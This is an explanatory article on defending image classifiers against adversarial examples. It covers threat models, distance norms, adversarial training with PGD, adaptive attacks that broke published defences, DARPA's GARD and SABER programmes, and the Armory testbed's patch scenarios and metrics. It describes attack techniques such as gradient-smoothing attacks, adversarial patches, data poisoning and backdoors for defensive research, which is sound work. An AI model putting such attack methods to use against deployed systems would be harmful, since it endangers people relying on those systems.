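# Scenario-based and broad-coverage defences against adversarial examples

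## Adversarial examples, threat models and three meanings of broad coverage

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has built or altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Researchers have proposed defences against such inputs for more than a decade, but most work against at most one way of altering the input, so an attacker can defeat them by using another. Scenario-based and broad-coverage defences aim to keep a model's outputs correct under many kinds of attack, or under every attack possible in a given situation.

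### Adversarial examples and threat models

In the usual illustration, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes) correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign. An attacker then changes each pixel by a tiny amount computed for this particular classifier. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it "yield". Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) define an adversarial example by two conditions in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. For a classifier f and an original image x with true label y, the altered image x′ must be close to x by some measure of distance, and f(x′) must differ from y.

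The closeness condition is more a research convention than a fact about attackers. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the wider field back to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by rewriting e-mails. In that older literature, the attacker could change every character. The term "adversarial example" came into use around 2014, when researchers found that surprisingly small changes to an input make deep neural networks err. The closeness condition is meant to keep the correct answer the same. If someone paints a yield sign over a stop sign, a classifier that answers "yield" is correct and has not been fooled. But many large changes also preserve the correct answer, and much of the argument about broad coverage concerns those changes.

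A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the particular wrong label the attacker chose. A model that withstands untargeted attacks also withstands targeted ones, so defenders normally test against untargeted attacks.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. A black-box attacker may still succeed with a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, building adversarial examples against it and trying them on the target. Serban and colleagues report that inputs designed to confuse a neural network can also mislead quite different types of model, which makes keeping the weights secret a weak protection.

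The attacker's means are the things he can alter, such as the pixel values in a file, the surface of a road sign or the words of a message. The perturbation set S(x) contains all the altered versions of x that the threat model allows him to use.

### Distances between images

For images, most researchers define S(x) by a distance. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the alteration is the list of differences δ = x′ − x. Three distances are in common use:

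- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number, max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- ℓ1 is the total of all the changes, Σ |δᵢ|.

The perturbation set of radius ε contains every valid image whose distance from x is at most ε.

If an attacker raises four grey pixels from 0.50 to 0.53, the change measures 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.06 in ℓ2 and 0.12 in ℓ1. If the attacker instead raises only one of them to 0.62, the change measures 0.12 in all three norms. The total change (ℓ1) is the same in both cases, but the largest change to a single pixel (ℓ∞) is four times greater in the second. A defence for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 therefore covers the first change but gives no guarantee for the second.

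The discrepancy is larger for a whole image. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The table compares two alterations of such a photograph with the standard radii used in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026).

| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
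| Usual radius on CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.5 | 12 |
| Every number shifted by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

The faint shift lies just inside the usual ℓ∞ set, but its ℓ1 size is eight times the usual radius. The white pixel lies well inside the usual ℓ1 set, but its ℓ∞ size is about thirty-two times the usual radius. In ℓ2 the two changes are almost equal in size, and both fall outside the usual set. A person would call either change trivial. A rotation by a few degrees, which a person might not notice, can be large in all three distances because it moves every edge onto different pixels.

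### Adversarial training

The most durable defence so far is adversarial training, in which the designer trains the model on attacked inputs generated during training. Its objective is a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label y. The inner maximum is over the altered images in S(x), from which the attacker picks the one with the highest loss. The outer minimum is over the weights, which the designer chooses to keep that loss low on average over the data.

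A training step begins with the attacker's part. The usual algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Tramèr and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues. For an ℓ∞ set it repeats the update

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{S(x)}\left( x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(f_\theta(x_i), y)) \right)$$

With ε = 8/255, a pixel with the original value 0.50 may range from 0.469 to 0.531. The algorithm starts at a random point in that range, say 0.520. The gradient shows whether raising the pixel would raise the loss. If so, the algorithm raises it by a fixed step α, say 0.010, to 0.530. Another step up would take it to 0.540, outside the allowed range, so the projection cuts it back to 0.531. The algorithm updates every other pixel in the same way at the same time. After perhaps ten rounds, the result is the attacked image x′. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust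 Deep Learning* (2025) compares several methods that use ten rounds. The designer then computes the loss on x′ with the label of the original image and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The next images go through the same procedure against the adjusted model.

With ten rounds of attack plus one adjustment, the training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a further problem, "robust overfitting", in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls markedly as training continues.

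### Algorithm, perturbation set, scenario

In the claim that a defence "stops an attack", "attack" may mean an algorithm such as PGD, a perturbation set such as the ℓ∞ ball, or a scenario. Much confusion about broad coverage comes from switching between these meanings.

In principle, adversarial training covers every attack algorithm, because the maximum in the formula is taken over every image in S(x), however the attacker finds it. A model that is right on the worst image in the set is right on all of them, including any that a future algorithm might find. In practice, PGD only approximates the maximum, and success on training images does not carry over perfectly to new ones, so the choice of algorithm still matters, chiefly for measurement. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two algorithms for an attacker who may change only a limited number of pixels. Pooled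 over the CIFAR-10 tests, the newer algorithm found adversarial examples for 455 inputs that the older one missed, and the older one found them for 263 that the newer one missed, although both searched the same set. Testing with either algorithm alone would therefore have overestimated the defences' robustness.

Changing the perturbation set reduces accuracy far more. Scionis and colleagues tested published CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attack algorithms, at the radii given above. Three of the models show the pattern. The figures are the percentages of 1,000 test images that each model still classified correctly.

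| Perturbation set used in training | Tested in ℓ∞ | Tested in ℓ2 | Tested in ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 67.8 | 70.9 | 10.3 |
| ℓ1 only | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 together | 35.5 | 58.9 | 41.3 |

The rows differ in more than the training set, so the comparison is not controlled, and nobody has shown that a radius of 12 in ℓ1 is "as hard" as 8/255 in ℓ∞. Still, the drop from 67.8% to 10.3% within one model is not unusual. Of the study's twelve CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ alone, none kept more than 16.5% in ℓ1. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also lists the failure to transfer between threat models among the main limitations of adversarial training, along with poor scaling to large models and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The dispute about broad coverage is therefore mostly about what S(x) should contain.

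A scenario includes more than a set. It comprises a task and its sensors, the attacker's aims, access and means, and the limits on attack and defence. If the task is to read road signs from a moving car, the attacker probably cannot change the pixel values the camera records, but can print a sticker and choose the sign and the angle. Someone has to work out from such facts which images could reach the model. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave its GARD programme this task in 2019.

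### Measured and certified robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack. (Clean accuracy is the share it gets right with no attack at all.) What a defender would like to know is the share that survives every alteration in the set. If δ*(x) is the smallest alteration that makes the model err on x, the ideal figure over a set D of labelled test images is

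$$\rho^*(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\, \|\delta^*(x)\| > \varepsilon \,\right]$$

that is, the fraction of images for which the smallest harmful alteration is larger than the radius. Nobody can compute δ*(x) exactly for a large network. An attack algorithm yields some harmful alteration, which may well be larger than the smallest one, or it yields none although one exists. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound. More effort by the attacker can lower it and can never raise it.

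A certificate approaches the same quantity from below. It is a proof that no alteration in a stated perturbation set changes the output for a given input, and a later section describes how researchers compute such proofs. The share of inputs with a correct and certified output cannot exceed the ideal figure, so:

certified accuracy ≤ ideal robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Certified defences offer proof, but only for a limited set of changes. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, randomized smoothing, a leading certification method, requires heavy computation, and the radii it can guarantee are typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, mentions a "Shadow Attack" on certified defences. Without invalidating the proof, the attack makes alterations that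 are large in the certified distance but still inconspicuous to a person.

### Why measured results collapse

A defence can look strong because it was tested against a weak attack. The remedy is to test it against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) made this a requirement because a strong defence has to withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. Designers must therefore at least try to break the finished defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences whose designers tested them against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

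Tramèr and colleagues then tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, most of which had been published with adaptive evaluations, and circumvented all of them. One defence replaced a standard component of the network with a rule that sets all but the largest signals in each layer to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the output jump abruptly, so the gradient that PGD relies on becomes useless. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the input and ran PGD on that, which found adversarial examples that the rule had hidden from ordinary PGD but not removed. They report that accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the rule.

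A second defence combined the votes of an ensemble of two-way classifiers, and its designers reported 57% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. Attackers removed some operations that made the gradient brittle and reduced accuracy to 5%. The original paper's claim of nearly 40% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was a warning sign. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so changing each by up to 0.5 can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then do better than guess among the ten classes.

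The attacks used existing tools. The defenders had mostly reused attacks that had broken earlier defences, without adapting them to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. They chose the defences to illustrate a variety of ideas, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how many published defences fail. They also accept that some of the ideas might help if properly evaluated. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied, and all of them acknowledged that the attacks worked.

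These failures all occurred within one declared perturbation set, where the defender knew exactly which alterations to expect. A claim of broad coverage extends to many sets, or to unknown ones, so an adaptive attacker has more options and the evaluator has more to check.

### Three meanings of broad coverage

The most modest meaning is coverage of several known kinds of change. The designer lists perturbation sets, such as the three distance balls above, or faint noise and small rotations, and replaces S(x) in the training formula with their union. The natural score is union accuracy, the share of inputs that the model gets right under every attack in the list. It can't exceed the model's accuracy under the most damaging single attack, so the ℓ∞-trained model in the table above could score at most 10.3% on the three distances together. The problem remains well defined and certificates remain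 possible, but any claim of robustness covers only the listed perturbation sets.

Coverage of kinds of attack unknown in advance is a different claim, because the designer has no set to put into the formula. The designer must instead rely on an assumption, such as that the attacker will avoid changes a person would notice, or that attacked inputs look unusual in some detectable way. To test such a defence, evaluators hold back certain kinds of attack while it is being built and try them afterwards. A good score is evidence about the kinds held back and weaker evidence about similar ones. Once the evaluators publish their attacks, later designers know about them, so the same attacks no longer test coverage of unknown kinds.

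The third meaning is coverage of everything a scenario permits. The physical and practical situation sets the limits, which may be tighter than an ℓ∞ ball in one respect and far looser in another. An attacker with a printer cannot adjust each pixel of the camera's image by 3%, but he can show anything he likes within the printed area. The defender also gains options, such as using a second sensor or declining to answer. This version is hard because somebody has to decide what the scenario permits, and no tester can try all of it.

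Success in one of these senses does not imply success in another. A model with high union accuracy over three distances may fail against a printed patch, and a patch defence that covers its whole scenario may give no protection against faint noise.

### How far a single set has come

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defended models with AutoAttack. Its maintainers restrict the designs they accept because some recurring designs stop standard attacks without making the model robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's lists. Against one familiar kind of perturbation, bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, the best robust accuracy is 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and 62.12% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at half that radius. The same models reach clean accuracies of 93.6% and 78.80%, compared with 99.50% and 91.00%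 for the best models without adversarial training.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) holds both records. It takes an adversarially trained model and suppresses small variations in its internal signals, which on CIFAR-10 raised the previous best of 73.71% by about 1.5 points. AutoAttack is an automated test, so an attack tailored to this extra step could lower the new figure. The ℓ∞ figures for more conventional models look fairly reliable, because when Scionis and colleagues attacked thirteen of them with a different ensemble of attacks, the average result differed from AutoAttack's by 0.2 points.

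The highest achievable accuracy is probably below 100%, because even people can't clearly recognise the original class in some attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at about 90%, based on a small study. The best model scores about fifteen points lower, even though the images are thumbnail photographs in only ten classes and researchers have trained against this perturbation set since 2017. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

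## The GARD programme: defending against the range of attacks in a scenario

Most published defences assume that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only by a small amount. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found these restrictions in well over fifty papers, many of which claimed to improve security, but found no real system whose attackers would have to obey them. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing any machine learning.

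### Five classes of attacker action

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect. This is the class for which they found no convincing case. A motorist who alters a number plate to mislead traffic cameras has some reason to keep it looking normal, but a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would serve him better, because it also defeats human reviewers.
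- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an input and may change it in any way that keeps its content. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, because his viewers will put up with obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine to a person. Suppose cameras at a site know the faces of a banned group, but the guards do not. Any member of the group may try any disguise, provided that the guards see an ordinary, mostly uncovered face.
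- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. A spammer can write any e-mail that delivers the advertisement, and a malware author can write any program that still does its damage.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all. A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can hold whatever he likes in front of it.

A spammer who writes a message from scratch has no original input x, so there is no distance from an original to measure. Adversarial training searches a set S(x) around each training input, so its formula does not apply to this attack.

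Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The best defence on MNIST came from Madry and colleagues, and nobody had broken it within its ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. The new attack left each digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched but changed the rest of the background without restriction, which reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. Neither result refutes Madry and colleagues, who never claimed to cover such changes, but an attacker who only needs the digit to stay legible has no reason to stay within that radius.

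In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier by lowering clean accuracy. With random CIFAR-10 photographs, an attacker would need about 16 attempts on average against the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, and about 200 against the best model without adversarial training.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues on this point, arguing that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers are present. The paper reproduces a comparison in which a defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. A designer who accepts Goodfellow's argument therefore needs to estimate how often such attackers will be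 present before choosing a defence.

### DARPA's case for broader defences

In February 2019, seven months after that paper, DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA's announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives the aim as "broad-based defenses that address the numerous possible attacks in a given scenario". It explains that existing defences protected models against attacks that the defences' designers had specified in advance, but failed in tests against other attacks.

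DARPA's funding call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described an arms race in which each new defence answered a known attack and a new attack soon got round it. Researchers were growing pessimistic and suspected that models might be much harder to defend than to attack. DARPA partly blamed a lack of theory, because designers who did not understand why models were vulnerable could only react to the latest attack. It therefore required proposals to address entire classes of threat scenario and excluded research solely on defences against specific attacks.

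### What makes up a scenario

DARPA listed eleven factors for defenders to consider, covering the attack, the system under attack, and what the defender may do in response. The table compares the main factors with the usual research setting of the time.

| Factor | Usual setting in 2019 | Added by GARD |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of learning | Altered inputs to a finished model | Poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data |
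| Access | White box or black box | Blind attacks, with little knowledge of the model and no chance to query it |
| Point of entry | The digital file | The physical object, such as a sticker on a street sign |
| Sensor | Still images | Audio and video, later several sensors together |
| Resources | Unlimited computation for the attacker | Stated limits on time and computation for both sides |
| Task | Classification | Detecting and locating objects, prediction, decisions |
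| Number of attacks | One at a time | Several in parallel |
| Form of defence | Fixed | Defences that detect attacks or adapt to them |

A change in one factor can make a defence useless. DARPA pointed out that keeping the model secret does not help against a blind attack, because the attacker does not need to see the model. A defence that protects the digital file inside the system does nothing about a sticker that was already on a road sign when the camera photographed it. The time available also matters, since a filter that takes a minute per image may be acceptable for sorting an archive but not for deciding when a car should brake.

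Two stages of learning, three levels of access, two points of entry and three kinds of sensor give 36 combinations, not counting differences in resources or task. DARPA told applicants that its tests would combine these factors in different ways and that their methods should be general enough to handle them. But a team could choose to defend against poisoning or against altered inputs, and could choose audio or video as its second kind of data after still images. DARPA therefore required more breadth from the programme as a whole than from any single defence.

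### Objectives, phases and limits

GARD's three objectives were to develop a theory of what makes a model defensible, a set of general defence algorithms based on principle, and a way to test defences in scenarios and find out which was most effective "in a particular situation, given available resources". The last objective recognises that the best defence may depend on the situation, which is a more modest aim than finding one defence for everything.

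DARPA kept the people who built defences apart from the people who tested them. An organisation that won a contract for theory or defences could not also build the testbed, and a separate government evaluator would devise the scenarios. This addressed a weakness in the field, where designers had often tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak.

The plan covered 48 months:

- Phase 1 (12 months) dealt with single sensors, such as one camera or one microphone.
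- Phase 2 (18 months) added several sensors of the same kind, black-box attacks, combinations of attacks, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model.
- Phase 3 (18 months) added mixtures of sensors, such as audio with video, along with white-box attackers. Defences could now gather extra data or change their behaviour during an attack.

Each phase was to include at least one test in the physical world, with the rest in digital form or in simulation.

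According to DARPA, Hava Siegelmann, the programme manager who launched GARD, compared the defence she wanted to the immune system, which she said recognises an attack, defeats it and remembers it to respond better next time. Memory helps a machine-learning model against repeated attacks, but broad coverage requires it to withstand an attack the first time, since a car that misreads a single stop sign may crash. In its funding call, DARPA warned that a method's resemblance to biology is no evidence of robustness and said it would judge every method by how well it defended a system.

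DARPA excluded data theft and attempts to reconstruct training data from a model, because GARD dealt only with attacks that make a model err. It also excluded game theory and the general use of AI in conflicts. It excluded robustness to random noise, reasoning that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that noise would almost never produce. Teams could use attack detection as one component, but DARPA would not fund methods that only detected attacks. It left ordinary cybersecurity to other programmes.

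GARD also excluded attacks on military systems and work with military data, because it was basic research. This is in some tension with Gilmer and colleagues' advice that every security paper should motivate its threat model with at least one real system. GARD's scenarios were meant to share the essential features of real systems without copying any particular military one.

### Can published attacks test coverage of unpublished ones?

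DARPA qualified its complaint about "specific attacks" in the same funding call, where it wrote that adversarial training is designed to work "against any attack algorithm leading to those particular input perturbations". The leading defence of 2019 was therefore not tied to a particular attack algorithm. According to DARPA, its weaknesses were that it trained slowly and protected only within the distance chosen beforehand. Tests by Scionis and colleagues, in which ℓ∞-trained models did badly against ℓ1 attacks, support the second objection.

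A harder problem is that the programme aimed to cover the attacks possible in a scenario, including any that an enemy keeps unpublished, but DARPA relied only on published attacks for testing. These were attacks already in the literature and those that would appear during the programme's four years. DARPA also barred the teams from developing new attacks to advance their research.

Attacks that appear during the programme can partly test how a defence handles unforeseen attacks. If a team freezes its defence in month 12 and someone publishes a new kind of attack in month 20, the defence's score against that attack is evidence of how it handles attacks the team did not foresee. This holds only if the defence stays frozen. DARPA promised teams ample notice to consider the scenarios before each evaluation, and if a team uses that time to adjust its defence to the new attack, the evaluation no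 longer tests the defence against an unforeseen one.

Published attacks are also a poor sample of what attackers could do. DARPA said that nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio system, so a defence for physical audio would have had a perfect record in 2019 only because there were no published attacks to test it against. DARPA anticipated this problem enough to offer to renegotiate a team's work if published attacks ran short.

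Adaptive attacks are the most serious omission. Tramèr and colleagues had to tailor their attacks to each defence they broke. The GARD team that built the testbed could adapt published attacks; DARPA's examples were moving them into the physical world or into black-box conditions. Such changes fit an attack to the scenario but do not target the weak point of a particular defence, as a determined opponent would. Under the rules as written, a good score would show that a defence withstands known attacks under varied conditions, but would give little evidence of whether it resists a tailored attack.

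Gilmer and colleagues had proposed a different test of breadth. The evaluator lists families of changes that preserve an image's content, withholds one or more families during training and then measures accuracy on those families. Gilmer and colleagues thought this more reliable than estimating the worst case, but admitted that it was unlikely to be a cure-all against an intelligent adversary.

One argument for the older approach is that a narrow set of allowed attacks makes a claim testable. If a designer reports a robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, anyone with the model can search for counterexamples and use simple arithmetic to check whether each one is allowed. The correct label rarely changes within such a small distance, so a computer can score thousands of attacks without human judges. If the designer claims to cover every attack on road signs, the designer and the tester must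 first agree on whether a bag over the sign counts as an attack.

Gilmer and colleagues grant part of this reply, since they credit the large number of follow-up papers to rules that researchers could state numerically. But the testable claims were often false, and by their count later attacks had shown eighteen published defences to be weaker than first reported. They expected more such reversals because finding the true worst case within a given distance is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general.

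DARPA's compromise was to give each scenario a specific threat model, with limits on both attack and defence, and to set numerical targets. A scenario specified this way is about as testable as a limit on perturbation distance, but the results apply only to the attacks the evaluator included. If the evaluator permits stickers but forgets that an attacker can tilt the sign, the test will not show whether the defence withstands tilting. The compromise still seems better than either alternative because critics can examine a written scenario and point out what it lacks, but it makes the choice of scenario as important as the choice of defence.

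### From the release of tools to SABER

The most visible products of GARD were tools for testing. In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced the public release of four resources from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research:

- Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in adjustable scenarios.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defences that existed before GARD and that the programme extended.
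- APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical adversarial patches (printed regions that mislead a vision model) against systems that detect objects.
- A collection of deliberately imperfect defences from Google Research, known to be broken, on which researchers could practise finding faults.

The last item responded to DARPA's observation that developers often believed a method would work across a range of attacks, then found that it failed after even minor deviations.

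In the Open Source Initiative's 2023 interview *How to secure AI systems*, Bruce Draper, who had taken over as programme manager shortly before the work began, said he did not believe that anyone could find "one defense that will be perfect forever". He expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, as in ordinary cybersecurity, where no such defence has ever appeared. In 2019 Siegelmann had spoken of making machine learning "incapable of being deceived".

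Draper's alternative was to share defences through ART. If developers everywhere build on ART, a researcher who finds a defence against a new attack can pass it to all of them at once. This is a sensible way to limit damage, but a new attack may still succeed until somebody has found and distributed a defence, so the approach does not cover every attack in a scenario.

He also told the Open Source Initiative that theory lagged behind practice and that there was "still a long way to go". Designers of machine-learning defences could not state how much security a defence provided, as cryptographers can for a key of a given length. The first of GARD's three objectives was therefore far from complete, with about a year of funding left.

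DARPA began to hand over the results in 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the agency gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for use across the Defense Department. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against both noise patterns and physical attacks. His claim compares GARD's defences with others and gives little indication of how many attacks still succeed. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Draper expected IBM to maintain ART and Two Six to maintain Armory.

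DARPA's next programme in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on attacking AI systems rather than defending them. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the agency wants a red team, a group authorised to act as the enemy, that can test military systems under realistic conditions. Most demonstrations of attacks had taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model, so they may not reflect how well the same attacks would work in the field. The announcement does not present SABER as a continuation of GARD.

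DARPA's programme page *SABER* describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown". Dust, distance and movement may spoil an attack that works in a laboratory, but an enemy may also have options that were missing from the laboratory tests. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's programme manager, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work was "overly focused on the model" and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

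SABER allows attacks that fell outside GARD. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) counts tampering with the computer environment in which a model runs as a valid attack, whereas GARD had left ordinary cybersecurity aside. Language models are out of scope because SABER concentrates on systems that classify or detect. The plan runs for 24 months, with nine months of exercises against unmanned ground vehicles and then a similar round against drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract to develop techniques and tools for these assessments.

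## Street scenes in simulation: how GARD measured a defence

Two Six Technologies built the Armory testbed for GARD. Its published scenarios and results show how the programme's broad aim was turned into tests.

### What a scenario specifies

Each entry in Armory's *Scenarios* specifies a task, a dataset, a model to attack, the attacker's aims and means, the measures of success, and usually some baseline attacks and a baseline defence. The tasks include speech recognition, speaker identification, object detection, tracking people in video and classifying land from satellite images, and other entries cover poisoned training data. The attackers differ considerably between entries. In the speech recognition entry, the attacker may aim for a transcript that contradicts the speaker but changes few of the words. The satellite model combines radar with optical images, but the attacker can alter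 only one of the two.

The entry for object detection in street scenes has these main parts.

| Part | Street-scene detection |
|---|---|
| Task | Find and label common objects in a town |
| Data | Simulated images, in colour or in colour with depth |
| Attacker's aim | Make the detector perform worse |
| Attacker's means | Fill one marked area with any pattern; with two sensors, alter the depth readings as well |
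| Timing | The attacker need not work in real time |
| Baseline attacks | Robust DPatch and Adversarial Patch |
| Baseline defence | JPEG compression |

A scenario written out like this is almost a perturbation set. It contains exactly the images that an attacker can produce by filling the marked area. The attacker cannot move the patch, add a second one or cover a road sign.

### From photographs to simulated patches

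The work on patches began with *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,011 photographs of physical patches. The team printed 60 patches on card, each ten inches across, and asked 20 volunteers to photograph them in public places with their phones. Each patch was meant to make one of three object detectors detect an object that was not there, such as an apple or a person.

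Braunegg and colleagues also pasted the patches into existing photographs digitally. Against Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, the patches designed for it produced the intended false object in 50% of the digital images but only 17% of the volunteers' photographs. The rate for any false object fell from 89% to 43%. Patch size contributed to these drops as well as printing and photography, because the digital patches covered 5–25% of the image and the photographed ones typically about 2%. Among patches covering less than a tenth of the image, the intended object appeared more often in the photographs (15%) than in the digital images (7%), although the rate for any false object still fell from 80% to 41%.

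Finished photographs are limited as a test of defences because nobody can redesign the patches in them to defeat a new defence. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, add that APRICOT does not label every object and that some of its patches fail against some detectors. Its successor, DAPRICOT (Dynamic APRICOT), therefore moved the patches into CARLA, a driving simulator built on a video-game engine. DAPRICOT has 15 scenes, each with a green screen in three shapes and from three distances, three heights and three camera angles.

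Much as in film, software replaces the green screen with another image, in this case the attacker's pattern, so an attacker can compute a new pattern for each scene and each defence. The dataset also records how the scene's lighting changed the screen's colours, and the software applies the same change to the pattern, so a patch in the shade looks darker.

GARD later used the same method for larger street scenes in CARLA. Liu and colleagues built a tool for the programme that lets researchers set the weather, time of day, traffic and sensor positions. The simulator tracks every object's position, so it labels the objects automatically. It can also place a colour camera at exactly the same point as a depth camera, which records the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

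### Two attacks and five measures

Both baseline attacks repeatedly adjust the pattern to increase the detector's errors. Armory describes the step that fits the pattern into the scene as differentiable for Adversarial Patch but not for Robust DPatch. Adversarial Patch can therefore calculate how each change to the pattern will affect the final image, while Robust DPatch presumably has to rely on a rougher estimate. In the street-level tests, Adversarial Patch did far more damage than Robust DPatch, even though it ran for 1,000 rounds and Robust DPatch ran for 2,000.

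With two sensors, the attacks also alter the depth readings, and the street-level settings specify a change of 3 metres. A flat printed sheet could not produce that change, so the attacker would need a shaped object or some way to interfere with the sensor.

A detector outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. To decide whether a box fits a real object, evaluators calculate intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Armory's metrics package uses a default threshold of 0.5 for both IoU and confidence, and defines four of the five measures as follows.

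- True positive rate: the share of real objects that have a fitting box with the right label.
- Misclassification rate: the share that have a fitting box with the wrong label.
- Disappearance rate: the share that remain, which the detector has in effect missed.
- Hallucinations per image: the number of confident boxes that fit no real object.

The fifth measure, mean average precision (mAP), does not depend on one confidence threshold. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The evaluator ranks the boxes by confidence and averages the precision recorded each time recall rises. Suppose a scene contains two pedestrians, and the detector's most confident box is right, its second wrong and its third right. Precision is 1 when the detector has found one pedestrian and 2/3 when it has found both, so the average precision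 is about 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all object classes. Confident hallucinations reduce it sharply because they rank above correct boxes.

### DFOM and DIBD

DARPA's funding call defined two scores for a new defence, based on four measurements. N is the accuracy with neither attack nor defence, P the accuracy under attack without a defence, M the accuracy under attack with the new defence, and B the accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defence. Then

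$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that the defence recovers. It is 1 if the defence recovers everything, 0 if it has no effect and negative if it makes matters worse. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) is the accuracy the defence recovers divided by the accuracy a baseline defence recovers. For example, if an attack reduces accuracy from 90% to 50%, and the baseline restores it to 60% while the new defence restores it to 80%, then the DFOM is 0.75 and the DIBD is 3.

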